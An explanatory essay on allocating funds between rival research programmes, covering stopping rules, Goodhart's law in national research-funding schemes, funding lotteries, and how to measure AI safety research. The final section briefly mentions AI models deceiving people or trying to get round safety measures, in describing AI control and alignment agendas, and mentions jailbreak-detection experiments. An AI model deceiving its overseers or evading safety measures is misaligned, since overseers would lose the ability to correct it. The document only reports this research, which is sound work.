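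The study compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career awards and relied on NIH grants. To make the groups comparable, the researchers gave more weight to NIH-funded scientists whose records more closely resembled those of the Howard Hughes appointees. They then compared how each group's output changed over time. Appointment raised the number of papers by an estimated 39 percent and the number among the most-cited 1 percent by 96 percent. The appointees also published 35 percent more papers that drew fewer citations than their least-cited earlier work. One would expect both increases if the appointees were taking greater risks.

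Weighting can correct only for differences that the researchers could measure. The institute's selectors may have recognised promise that publications did not yet show, so some appointees might have done better anyway. Appointment also brought generous funding, prestige and freedom from writing proposals, and the study cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of tolerating failure. The study is good evidence for the whole package when it goes to outstanding scientists. It is weaker evidence for giving B another five years, because the institute chose people rather than programmes, and those people were free to leave an approach that was not working.

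### An agency that ends projects early

ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for high-risk energy research, supervises its grants much more closely. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), the law gives programme directors the authority and the duty to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations. The directors serve renewable three-year terms. ExecutiveGov reports that the agency reviews each project's milestones and work plan every quarter. According to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone*, managers can quickly end a project that does not progress.

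*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) studies these decisions using the agency's internal data. Staff could abandon a project, raise or cut its budget, or lengthen or shorten its timeline. They made changes often, especially to timelines, and responded more strongly to poor performance than to good. Staff therefore used their power to intervene mainly to limit losses.

Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than other projects of about the same final size. Comparing projects of similar size is important because a project with less money would be expected to produce less anyway. Staff may have correctly identified weak projects, but the cut itself could have caused some of the difference, for instance if a team had planned to publish in the year it lost. It is also impossible to tell from short-term outputs whether an abandoned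 project would have succeeded ten years later.

Goldstein and Kearney conclude that combining active management with a high tolerance for risk at the start can make public research funding more productive. In separate work, they found that ARPA-E's programme directors tended to choose proposals on which expert reviewers disagreed, without a significant loss in short-term performance. The ability to stop projects early may have made those choices easier to defend, though neither finding proves this.

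Ending an ARPA-E project is also a much smaller decision than closing B. The Association of American Universities (AAU, 2026), which campaigns for the agency, counts $4.21 billion in funding across more than 1,700 projects, or about $2.5 million each. If ARPA-E ends one battery project, other teams can continue with the same chemistry. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues think the agency's model suits research with a practical mission on technologies still at an early stage of improvement. The model is a much worse fit for a theory that may need decades before its first serious test.

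A funder can combine the Howard Hughes and ARPA-E approaches by being strict with individual projects while giving the programme time. With 37 units for B, it could support a dozen projects, end the ones that stall, and give their money to other projects in B. Repeated failures across the dozen would also be better evidence against B than one team's failure, unless the projects all depended on the same instrument or method.

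### Choosing a stopping rule

| Rule | What triggers the decision | Main weakness | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | A date | The date may come before any evidence does | Slow work with few interim signs |
| Milestones set by the camp | A result the camp said it expected | The camp can choose easy ones | Programmes with a clear work plan |
| Reduction to a floor | A run of poor scores | The floor may be too small to be useful | Cheap work that can continue on a small scale |
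| Ending with an option to return | Strong evidence against the programme | The experts may have dispersed | Programmes waiting for an instrument or a result from elsewhere |

A fixed term protects a programme from a nervous funder, but the length of the term should depend on how soon a good programme would show results. If a good programme has a 10 percent chance of a visible result each year, it needs seven years before it is more likely than not to have produced one. With a three-year term, the funder would have to decide knowing hardly more than it did at the start.

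Milestones work better when the camp also states how likely it is to reach them. Suppose B's camp estimates an 80 percent chance of reaching a milestone within three years if its approach is right, and A's camp estimates a 30 percent chance if the approach is wrong. Missing the milestone shifts the odds against B by 3.5 to 1, and missing two such milestones shifts them by about 12 to 1. Reaching an easy milestone, with chances of 95 and 85 percent, provides almost no evidence for B, because it shifts the odds in B's favour by only 1.1 to 1. The funder should therefore ask the rival camp for its estimate before accepting a milestone. It should also check that the milestone concerns the original problem. Otherwise B could drift to a different problem, as Carnap did, while meeting every target.

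A funding floor makes sense for longer than many funders would expect. Suppose the funder in the main example has cut B to 10 units and given A the other 90. Assuming that one of them is right, keeping B at 10 gives a better chance of success than closing it as long as the funder's credence in B is above about 5 percent. For credence to fall that far from 30 percent, the odds against B must grow by a factor of a little over eight. This would take 25 years at the rate in the table of barren years, or just over three with the quicker signs of progress, when each barren year doubles the odds against B. If B needs a critical mass, however, the funder should either pay for a workable programme or close it.

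A funder can make closing programme B easier to reverse by paying its researchers to finish their experiments, publish their failures, and store data and equipment that would be expensive to replace. Keeping B open at a minimum of 10 units per round costs 30 units over three rounds. If reviving B later would also cost 30 units, closing it is cheaper only if the funder expects to wait more than three rounds before reviving it, and only if somebody will still know how to do the work.

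The funder also has to decide when B may apply again. For individual grants, the European Research Council bars some applicants rejected at an early stage from reapplying to the same scheme for two years (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024, *Designing Scientific Grants*). This saves reviewers' time, but two years may pass without any change in B's prospects. For a whole programme, an event is usually a better trigger than a date. By 1838, telescopes were good enough to settle a question about the stars that another review in 1700 could not have settled. When it closes B, the funder can write down which new instrument or finding would change its mind, and ask someone outside A's camp to watch for it.

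## How researchers respond, and how to tell whether the scheme helped

In the earlier examples, the pass rates and success functions stayed the same whatever the funder did with them, but real researchers know how the funder pays. If B's camp stands to lose 10 units for publishing fewer papers than A's, its members will plan their work with the paper count in mind, and the count will no longer measure what it did before.

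### What people do once money follows a measure

This is an instance of Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, argued in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government tries to use it for control. The usual version today is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A count of papers may track progress well while the main way to publish more is to discover more, but paying for papers gives researchers a reason to find other ways to raise the count.

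The easiest way for researchers to raise their paper count is to split each study into several papers. Suppose a laboratory has 100 working days, and each study needs 20 days of research and each paper 5 days of writing. With one paper per study, it finishes four studies and publishes four papers. With two papers per study, it publishes 6.7 papers but finishes 3.3 studies, so its paper count rises by two-thirds while the research it completes falls by a sixth.

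If A's laboratories do this and B's do not, a proportional rule gives A 62.5 units of funding, when each programme would otherwise have received 50. If B's laboratories then do the same, each programme receives 50 again, but the funder gets a sixth less research from both. After that, neither programme can go back to one paper per study on its own without losing money.

Researchers can also move to topics that score well. If the funder counts confirmed predictions, B's researchers may stop working on the hard questions where they disagree with A and make safe predictions that A's theory would also yield. This is particularly bad for a funder of rival programmes, because confirming a prediction that both theories make is no evidence about which programme is right.

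A camp can also withhold weak results. If B's researchers run ten tests, pass five, and report all the passes but only one failure, their apparent pass rate is 83 percent. The funder can prevent this by counting only tests that the camp registered in advance and treating any unreported test as a failure. It can limit splitting by asking each camp for its ten best pieces of work, so that an eleventh earns nothing. Changes of topic are harder to prevent because the funder would need to know what the camp would otherwise have studied.

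### What five countries counted

Most of the evidence on these responses comes from performance-based research funding, in which national schemes distribute core university research money according to assessed past results. European governments used to allocate this money largely according to each university's past funding and size. Lepori, Jongbloed and Hicks (2023), in *Introduction. Understanding vertical and horizontal complexities in public research funding*, attribute the change to tighter budgets and a growing belief in competition. The UK was the first country in Europe to stop basing allocations on past funding, according to Geuna and Piolatto (2015).

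| Country | What the scheme counted | Money that followed |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Panels' grades for research, its wider effects and the research environment | About £2 billion a year |
| Australia, from 1995 | Publications, research income and postgraduate students | A$761 to A$1,061 per paper between 1995 and 2000 |
| Australia, 2010 to 2018 | Grades for each discipline at each university | A$10.1 million in 2016 |
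| Norway, from 2004 | Publication points and outside income | A small share of research funding |
| Italy | Panels' grades, with citation data in some fields | About 24 percent of core university funding |
| New Zealand, from 2003 | Grades for individual academics (55 percent), research degrees (25 percent) and outside income (20 percent) | About NZ$315 million a year |

The value of an Australian paper comes from Lab Online's *We're publishing (and perishing) as fast as we can*. For the later Australian scheme, Excellence in Research for Australia (ERA), the *Consultation Paper* for an official review put the A$10.1 million at 0.6 percent of research block grants. The Italian share combines two figures from the University for Foreigners of Perugia's *Research Quality Assessment*: about 30 percent of core funding is merit-based, and the national assessment determines about 80 percent of that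 portion.

Much of this money would have gone to the same universities anyway. If payment depends on score multiplied by size, an Italian university that employs 10 percent of the country's academics and scores 5 percent above the average would get 10.5 percent of the assessed money instead of 10. Since that money is about a quarter of core funding, its core funding would rise by only 1.2 percent. lavoce.info's *Il gattopardo all'università* argues that the indicators for the merit-based portion depend so heavily on size that they cancel any real redistribution.

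Size can even outweigh an improvement in quality. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Vqr 2020-24* warned that Rome's Sapienza and the University of Florence could lose merit money despite better quality scores than in the previous assessment, because changes in their staff numbers had altered how much work assessors expected from them. A larger total budget might partly offset the loss. For a funder of A and B, the useful figure is therefore the difference between each programme's payment and what it would have received without the scores.

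Researchers respond to more than the amount of money at stake. Lepori and colleagues report that researchers' responses to a national scheme depend largely on how their university applies it. Butler, in *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas*, found that many Australian universities passed the money down to the departments, or even the individuals, who had "earned" it. Researchers at these universities had a much stronger incentive than those whose universities spread the money evenly. Lepori and colleagues add that a scheme can affect people by making competition seem normal, and that the harm from this may exceed the benefit of the financial incentive.

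The Italian evidence suggests that stronger incentives matter. Bratti, Cicero and colleagues found effects only from the second national assessment, which influenced the incentives of universities and researchers more strongly. Even then, they found no increase in the number of articles or in the share among the most cited.

### The dispute over Australia's publication counts

The best-known evidence of harm comes from Australia. Butler reported in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003) that the country's share of papers in the Science Citation Index, a database of journal articles, had risen by 25 percent in a decade. But its rank by citation impact among 11 OECD countries had fallen from sixth in 1988 to tenth in 1993, and it was still falling further behind ninth place. Butler blamed funding that paid universities and departments for how much they published,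 with little attention to quality or impact.

The explanation is plausible, because researchers quickly worked out what a paper was worth, and splitting a study into three would have tripled the payment. But according to Lab Online, the government added publications to the formula in 1995, so the formula cannot easily explain a fall in the rankings that had happened by 1993. It could have contributed only to the later widening of the gap. A country can also fall in a ranking because others improve.

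van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated and extended the analysis with longer time series. They concluded that Butler's main findings were wrong and that the available data contradicted her claim of rising output and declining impact. Neither side had a second Australia without the formula, so their disagreement is partly about which trends to attribute to it. The case is reasonable evidence that academics notice what a paper is worth, but a funder shouldn't cite it as proof that paying for papers lowers their quality.

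Norway tried to count publications more carefully by basing points on the type of publication, the number of authors and which of two prestige levels the journal belonged to (Research on Research Institute, *Norway*). This made it less profitable to add authors or publish in weak journals, but splitting a study into two articles could still earn more points than publishing it as one. Researchers who compared Norway with Australia concluded that Norway's model had worked better. In *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?*, van den Besselaar and Sandström (2017) replied that the comparison's own evidence contradicted this conclusion.

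### Where the schemes stand in 2026

Several of these governments have since abandoned or replaced their measures. In 2025, Norway stopped paying universities for publication points, although it kept indicator-based funding for hospitals and public research institutes. According to Kanalregisteret's *Academic publishing is no longer part of the funding of higher education* (2024), the ministry calculated payments from figures two years old, so universities would receive nothing for their 2023 points.

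Australia's education minister ordered a halt to ERA before its planned 2023 round. Research Professional News' *End of time-consuming Australian research assessment exercise causes both relief and concern* reported relief among some researchers and annoyance about wasted preparation. The Australian Research Council's *Excellence in Research for Australia* now says that ERA has ceased and that information about a new evaluation framework will follow.

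New Zealand cancelled the next round of its Performance-Based Research Fund in 2024. Academics had to assemble individual portfolios for panels to grade, and the Otago Daily Times' *Researching the best way forward for academic inquiry* puts the cost at about NZ$40 million. If that covers one six-year round, it is about 2 percent of what the fund distributed. This doesn't count the research the academics would have done instead. Payments under the old fund will continue until the end of 2028, according to the Tertiary Education Commission's *Government announces final design for Tertiary Research Excellence Fund*.

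The replacement starts in 2029 and will not use panels to grade individuals. The New Zealand Ministry of Education's *Tertiary Research Excellence Fund* lists the weights: 30 percent for research degree completions, 30 percent for citations adjusted for field, 25 percent for external research income, 7.5 percent for commercialisation and 5 percent for influence on policy. The other 2.5 percent supports research capacity outside the universities. In the New Zealand Government's *Tertiary Research Excellence Fund focused on driving economic growth* (2026), the minister promised lower compliance costs and more attention to impact.

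The government will probably save money, since Geuna and Piolatto found that assessment by metrics costs less than assessment by peers, which costs less than allocating money through research councils. But it is giving up the only part of the old scheme in which someone judged the research itself. Adjusting citation counts for field also would not remove the larger camp's advantage if A and B are in the same field.

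The UK has kept its panels and changed the weights. In the 2021 Research Excellence Framework (REF), research outputs counted for 60 percent. Jisc's *Research Excellence Framework 2029* describes the original plan for the next exercise, which gave 50 percent to contributions to knowledge, 25 percent to impact and 25 percent to people, culture and environment. Politicians and research-intensive universities objected to the lower weight on research quality, and the science minister paused the exercise in September 2025. When it resumed, the organisers set the weights at 55, 25 and 20 percent. They published the final rules in November 2026, two years before the deadline for submissions (REF 2029, 2026).

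The REF's organisers partly guard against splitting by recommending that universities submit no more than five outputs per researcher. The environment statements are easier to embellish. Times Higher Education's *Fears over ‘polishing’ of REF statements spark audit calls* reports that a pilot found only a handful of statistics that panels could use to compare universities fairly, so the statements will rely heavily on narrative. One professor expected universities to use AI to polish them until they all followed the same formula. Simon Green, a university leader who sat on a pilot panel, thought auditors would struggle to prove misrepresentation unless they found a very technical breach.

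### What carries over to rival programmes

Camps have more to gain from gaming a measure than most universities do. If a funder takes away 10 of B's 37 units, B loses 27 percent of its money, compared with the 1.2 percent that the imaginary Italian university gained. Because there are only two camps, everything A's camp gains also comes from B, whereas a university that inflates its count takes a little from each of many others.

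Managers matter here too. A camp's leaders might share its money evenly or give it all to the laboratories that raised the score, and the same transfer from the funder would affect researchers very differently in the two cases. The funder should ask how each camp divides its money before deciding how strongly to tie funding to the score.

The frequent changes of scheme could be a problem for slow programmes. If programme B needs fifteen years to reach a decisive result, its researchers have little reason to plan for a measure that the funder may drop after five. They may sensibly concentrate on work that earns funding now. A funder could write the measure into each grant and keep it for that grant's full term, even if it adopts a better measure for new grants.

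A funder cannot learn from the university schemes whether scores identify the better approach. A university can improve its grades by hiring different people, and it has no core assumptions that could turn out to be false, whereas B's camp cannot give up its core assumptions and still be B. Assessment may still influence the balance between camps, as heterodox economists argue it did in Britain, but none of these schemes was designed to test which camp was right.

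### Why the better record may be the wrong place for more money

Even when researchers don't game the count of results, it can mislead the funder about where to put its next unit of funding. Suppose programme A has 60 units and produces 30 confirmed results in a round, while programme B has 40 units and produces 12. A averages 0.5 results per unit and B averages 0.3. If funding were divided in proportion to confirmed results, A's share would rise to about 71 of the 100 units. The table shows how many results each programme would have produced at other levels of funding, though the funder does not know these figures.

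| Units received | A's results | B's results |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21 | 7 |
| 40 | 26 | 12 |
| 50 | 29 | 16 |
| 60 | 30 | 19 |
| 70 | 31 | 21 |

A's last 10 units added only one result, perhaps because its best laboratories already had all the money they could use. B's last 10 added five, because it had spent much of its earlier money on equipment. If the funder moves 10 units from A to B, the total rises from 42 results to 45. If it moves 10 units from B to A, the total falls to 38, even though A has the better average at every level of funding in the table.

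Past funding also affects a programme's record. Dividing each programme's results by its budget corrects for differences in funding within a single round, but not for the equipment, staff and later grants that earlier money brought.

Some measures reward a programme for having won money before. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* compared successful and unsuccessful British applicants, using statistical weights to make the two groups similar. Winning an award had no statistically significant effect on publications or citations, but it substantially raised later research income. A scheme that counts external income, as New Zealand's will, would score the winners higher even if the award had not made them more productive.

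Luck can make the scheme look harmful even when it has had no effect. If ten equally good programmes each have an even chance of passing each of ten tests, the top scorer will pass 7.4 on average and the bottom scorer 2.6. In the next round, both will pass five on average. A funder that gave more to the top scorer and less to the bottom scorer would see the first programme's score fall and the other's rise. It might conclude that the money did harm, when the scores changed only because the first round's luck did not last.

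### The New Zealand lottery

A funder can separate the effect of money from that of talent and luck by awarding grants through a lottery. If the draw is fair, the winners and losers will be equally able on average, so a large enough difference in their later results must come from the funding.

Since 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand has drawn lots to award its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional health research. Reviewers first shortlisted suitable applications, and the council then chose among them at random. In *Funding by Lottery*, a letter to the journal *mBio*, Barnett (2016) complained that there was little research on research funding and saw such lotteries as an opportunity to do more. In *Reply to "Funding by Lottery"*, Casadevall and Fang (2016) agreed and strongly suspected that researchers without funding would prove less productive.

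Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, followed 88 of the applicants for an average of 3.8 years. They expressed the effect of winning as a rate ratio, where 1 means winners and losers produced at the same rate.

| Outcome | Estimated rate ratio | 95 percent credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 0.95 | 0.67 to 1.39 |
| Citations | 1.06 | 0.79 to 1.43 |

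The best estimate is that winners published 5 percent less than losers and got 6 percent more citations. But the intervals are so wide that winning could have cut publications by a third or raised them by 39 percent. The estimated increase for Howard Hughes appointees was also 39 percent, so the trial cannot rule out an effect of that size and is not evidence that funding makes no difference. Philip Clarke, one of the researchers, told HERC, the health economics centre at Oxford, that the results were inconclusive and the study was a proof of concept.

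Some losing applicants may have found money elsewhere, in which case the measured effect would be smaller than the difference between having funding and having none. Explorer Grants are also small and meant for risky ideas, and a count of papers after four years is a poor test of whether such an idea was worth trying.

A similar trial would need about 700 researchers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent increase in publications. Many schemes are too small to reach that number alone, but funders could combine their lotteries. Clarke and his colleagues are already working with the British Academy, which uses a lottery in its small grants scheme. Barnett and colleagues argue that wider use of lotteries could give governments robust estimates of what research funding achieves.

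Studies without random assignment are a weak substitute for randomised trials. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found no effect of a Russian grant for young medical researchers, even after adjusting for how much applicants had published before. Estimates in the similar studies it reviewed varied widely, and one group of funded physicists published six more articles than rejected applicants. These differences might reflect the grants, the research fields or how well each panel chose whom to fund.

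### Randomising part of the money

A funder of A and B can adapt the lottery to estimate marginal returns. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* suggests that, for larger grants, researchers may accept a system in which reviewers fund outstanding applications, reject poor ones and draw lots for those in between. The middle group is the right one to study because its projects would gain or lose money if a programme's budget changed slightly.

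The funder would hold separate draws within A and B. Suppose 20 winners in A produce an average of 3.2 results each and 20 losers produce 2.9, while winners in B average 2.0 and losers 1.2. A's researchers produce more whether they win or lose, but a grant adds 0.8 results in B and only 0.3 in A. If the grants are the same size, the next one should go to B.

The funder should not trust that answer, though, because it rests on so few projects. If the number of results varies as much as counts of independent events usually do, the half-point difference between the two effects is smaller than its standard error of about 0.7. The funder would need about 290 winners and 290 losers in each programme to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of that size. It could reach those numbers over several rounds, provided the programmes do not change too much in the meantime.

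Researchers may also object. In the same survey of Explorer Grant applicants, 25 percent thought random selection was inappropriate for those grants, and support was lower for other types of funding. Winners liked the lottery more than losers did. A funder that wants both camps to keep cooperating should therefore explain the lottery before anyone applies, and randomise only a small part of the budget at first.

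Funders have begun testing how they assess applications, which is easier than randomising who gets money. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main British public funder, announced several trials starting in October 2026. According to Innovate UK's *UKRI modernises grant assessment for the age of AI*, one will compare an AI system's conclusions about past applications with UKRI's actual decisions. This can show where the two disagree but not which was right, because UKRI never learned what the rejected projects would have produced with its funding. UKRI would learn more if it used a lottery to decide some of the applications on which the system and the reviewers disagree.

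### A reserved share outside the rule

The funder cannot tell from a grant lottery whether the rule itself has changed how people work. For that, it needs some researchers whose money does not depend on their scores. It could set aside 10 of its 100 units, choose laboratories at random from both programmes, and guarantee their funding for two rounds. Asking for volunteers would not work, because laboratories that expect to score badly would have the most reason to volunteer.

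A programme at its floor cannot lose more money, but its researchers can still earn more by raising the score, whereas the reserved laboratories gain nothing from the funder by doing so. Their researchers may still care about the measure if universities use it when hiring.

The funder should compare the two groups on something it does not pay for, such as whether an outside laboratory can reproduce their findings. If the laboratories under the rule publish 40 percent more papers but have no more findings that others can reproduce, the funder has probably paid for splitting the same work into more papers. If they do better on both, the incentive may be working.

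The measure that determines funding cannot by itself show whether the scheme helped. In Times Higher Education's *Incoming Research England chief eyes simpler REF-funding link*, Christopher Smith, the government's choice to lead Research England, which distributes England's share of the money, calls the REF an "inbuilt" test that the research budget is producing excellence. But universities spend years preparing for the REF, so better grades could mean better research or better preparation.

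### Comparing the rule with a fixed split

The funder also needs to know whether moving money between programmes did more good than leaving the shares alone. If it follows an allocation rule for ten years and A solves the problem, A might have solved it just as soon with its original 63 units. With only one problem and one pair of programmes, the funder can't observe what would have happened if the shares had stayed fixed.

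A funder that supports work on many problems can test the allocation rule by randomly assigning half of the problems to it and keeping the initial funding shares fixed for the other half. Judges who do not know which problems are in which group can then assess the progress on each. The funder should decide when and how to judge progress before the first transfer of money, because a rule that concentrates money may look good after three years and bad after fifteen.

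The main obstacle to telling whether the rule helped is having too few problems to compare. If programmes under a fixed split solve 80 percent of their problems and the rule raises this to 90 percent, the funder needs about 200 problems in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. Rating progress on a scale requires fewer problems, but detecting an improvement of half a standard deviation still takes about 63 in each group. Few funders have that many pairs of rival programmes, so several would have to use the same rule and pool their results.

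A funder with only A and B could toss a coin in each round to decide whether to follow the rule or leave the shares unchanged. With three-year rounds, it would get six comparisons in 18 years, and they would not be independent, because a laboratory that closes in one round is still closed in the next.

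## Measuring the results of AI safety research

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm that nobody intended. Its funders may never get a safe chance to see whether it has succeeded, unlike funders of speech recognition research, who can wait to see whether machines learn to recognise speech. The systems that worry AI safety researchers most do not exist yet, so funders can measure results only on today's systems, and researchers disagree about what those results are worth.

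### The main agendas

AI safety researchers usually call a research programme a research agenda. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers a year of public work on about 70 agendas. According to Shallow Review's *Methodology*, the reviewers grouped work by similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators", so an agenda need not have a hard core in Lakatos's sense. They spent only about two hours on each entry and mostly included work that was ready to publish, so the review is a better guide to what researchers are doing than to how well their work is going.

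The largest group works on training methods, which change a model's behaviour by rewarding or correcting its output. Arb Research calls this iterative alignment and puts the workforce at more than 500 full-time equivalents, mostly at AI companies. Interpretability researchers study activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer, to find out why it gave that answer. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to judge work that people cannot efficiently check. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue before a judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's mistakes. Mathematical theorists try to work out what a system would do from a precise description of its goals, before anyone builds it. One idea is mild optimisation, in which a system looks for a good enough outcome instead of the best one, because the best outcome according to a slightly wrong goal could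 be terrible.

These agendas compete for researchers and money, but only some contradict each other. According to Arb Research, iterative alignment depends on assuming, among other things, that it would be hard for a model to deceive people on its first attempt, and that training a model to do what people want also stops it from doing what they don't. Researchers in another agenda, AI control, assume that a model is already trying to get round its safety measures, and look for ways to get useful work from it anyway. These assumptions cannot all be true of the same model, but a funder may still want both agendas, since control is a useful safeguard if training fails.

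Other agendas compete only as methods for the same task. If an interpretability tool and a simple classifier can both detect dangerous requests, a company needs only the better one. In other cases, agendas depend on one another, so ranking them against each other would make little sense. A training method needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones, which is the problem scalable oversight addresses. Interpretability could show whether training changed how a model works or only how it behaves in tests.

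### Whether results on today's models count

The central dispute is whether a method that works on today's models is likely to work on much more capable ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives reasons for doubt. It argues that nobody can safely put a very advanced system in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers have to use proxies, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply.

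In most sciences, later work corrects mistakes in that kind of judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory led the field to abandon the idea. But researchers might discover a similar mistake about an advanced AI system only after its developers had released it. Bowkis and colleagues also list dividing resources between research directions as a task at which human judgement is systematically flawed, which is a problem for any funder of rival agendas.

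They also warn against treating evidence that rests on shared assumptions as independent. Suppose five studies each favour, by 3 to 1, the view that a system is safe. If the studies are independent, together they favour it by 243 to 1, and someone who began with even odds should be 99.6 percent confident. If all five depend on the same doubtful assumption and add nothing to one another, the odds are still 3 to 1, and that person should be only 75 percent confident.

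Other researchers want measured progress now because they distrust promises of usefulness later. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reasoned that if a technique will eventually help with ambitious tasks, it should make something new possible today. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, even a vague and approximate version should already be useful.

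Passing a test today is weak evidence that a safety method will keep working if methods that will later fail often pass too. Suppose a method that would keep working on far more capable models has a 90 percent chance of passing now, and one that would stop working has a 60 percent chance. A pass is then only 1.5 times as likely from a method that will last, while a failure is 4 times as likely from one that will not. With these numbers, a funder can use current tests to reject methods that fail, but cannot treat a pass as proof that a method will last.

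Agendas that need capable models to work at all are an exception. A debate between two weak systems may fail because they argue badly, which would be little evidence about debates between stronger ones.

### Benchmarks that reward general ability

Even on today's models, a safety score may measure general ability rather than safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks differed from tests of general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined them into one capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most. This score captured about 71 percent of the variation between the models. They then compared each safety benchmark's ranking of the models with the ranking by capability.

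A correlation of 100 percent would mean the two rankings were identical. The average correlation between capability tests was 67.5 percent, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40 percent as low. They scored every benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model, so a negative correlation means the more capable models did worse.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
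|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, for research on scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that get models to do harmful things | −31.4% |
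| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely followed general capability. A company could raise those scores by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of subject. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time. The Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy across language models, because it combines calibration with accuracy. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1 percent. The Brier score suited IARPA's forecasting tournament, where accuracy was the aim, but a funder that used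 it to compare models' calibration would mostly reward the more accurate ones.

If camp A tests its method on a large model and camp B on a small one, a safety benchmark that also rewards general capability will favour A. The remedy is to apply both methods to the same model and measure how much each changes the score. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers would keep to this convention, since they have abandoned similar controls before. They prefer benchmarks designed to separate safety from capability. But a funder, unlike a research community, can make the comparison a condition of the grant.

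A high correlation between a safety benchmark and general capabilities suggests that the property it measures will improve anyway as models become more capable, so the funder's money may do more good elsewhere, even if the property is important. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. Ren and colleagues also conclude that alignment theory is a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research, which goes well beyond their evidence. They compared benchmarks, not the results of theoretical work, and they left out interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks.

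These correlations can change, and the models in the study included Llama 3 and Mixtral 8x22B, which newer systems have long overtaken. Ren and colleagues thought that one language test, ANLI, might have measured something distinct in earlier models before it came to track general ability. A funder who wanted to use any of the benchmarks in 2026 would have to recalculate the correlation.

Researchers have recommended that anyone who creates a new safety benchmark report how strongly its scores correlate with capability, and at least one public funder, AISI, has taken up the idea. Its *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, a list of research it wants done, includes a benchmark for judging AI systems' research advice. Whoever builds the benchmark would have to show that its scores are uncorrelated with general progress from more computing power and from training on problems with checkable answers.

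### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers had measures of their own, and one of their largest agendas did better on those than on practical tasks. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list:

activations ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here b is a constant, each d is a feature's fixed direction, and each z is how strongly that feature is present. For any one piece of text, nearly all the z's are zero. Training rewards the autoencoder for reconstructing the activations accurately and for using few features. Researchers hoped that each feature would match a concept people could recognise, such as violence or a question, and that they could then read off which concepts a model was representing.

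In 2025, Smith and colleagues tried the method on a task that mattered outside interpretability, detecting harmful intent in users' requests to the model Gemma 2. Their baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each activation. They trained on 4,046 examples and held out 3,850 others, which came from different sources and contained unfamiliar jailbreaks. They expected a classifier that used only a few meaningful features to perform better on the unfamiliar examples, because it would be less likely to learn coincidental patterns.

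The linear probe was almost perfect even on unfamiliar examples, scoring about 0.999 where guessing would score 0.5. A classifier using one autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar requests but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Retraining the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap. Even a probe on the autoencoder's full reconstruction did slightly worse than one on the original activations, so the autoencoder had lost some useful information.

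The autoencoders did help reveal a flaw in the data. One of the best features for separating the two groups responded to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless examples contained questions. Fixing this probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison was a little unfair to the autoencoders. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could spot similar flaws. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the same researchers, reported that classifiers built on autoencoders did not consistently beat simple baselines, and warned that accurate reconstruction may be a poor guide to usefulness.

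Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of fundamental work on sparse autoencoders and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. They based the decision on more than one experiment. Other teams had failed to beat baselines on other tasks, the known flaws were accumulating, and the clear successes were mostly in narrow or contrived settings. They kept using sparse autoencoders to explore puzzling behaviour, and said they might return to the fundamental work if someone made progress on its main problems.

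Marks objected that the experiment did not test the main claims about sparse autoencoders. Even if an autoencoder perfectly split a model's activations into concepts people understand, a classifier limited to a few of those concepts might not handle unfamiliar examples any better than a linear probe. He also does not count a linear probe as interpretability when researchers use it only to classify requests. On that view, the result should lower confidence in interpretability as a whole rather than in sparse autoencoders specifically. He would have preferred a test in which people choose the classifier's features based on their understanding of them.

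One of the DeepMind researchers answered that detecting harmful intent was an important task, and that successful uses should be easier to find if the method were as good as people had hoped. Marks partly agreed, saying that researchers who had hoped for a complete and accurate inventory of a model's concepts probably did have to change their minds.

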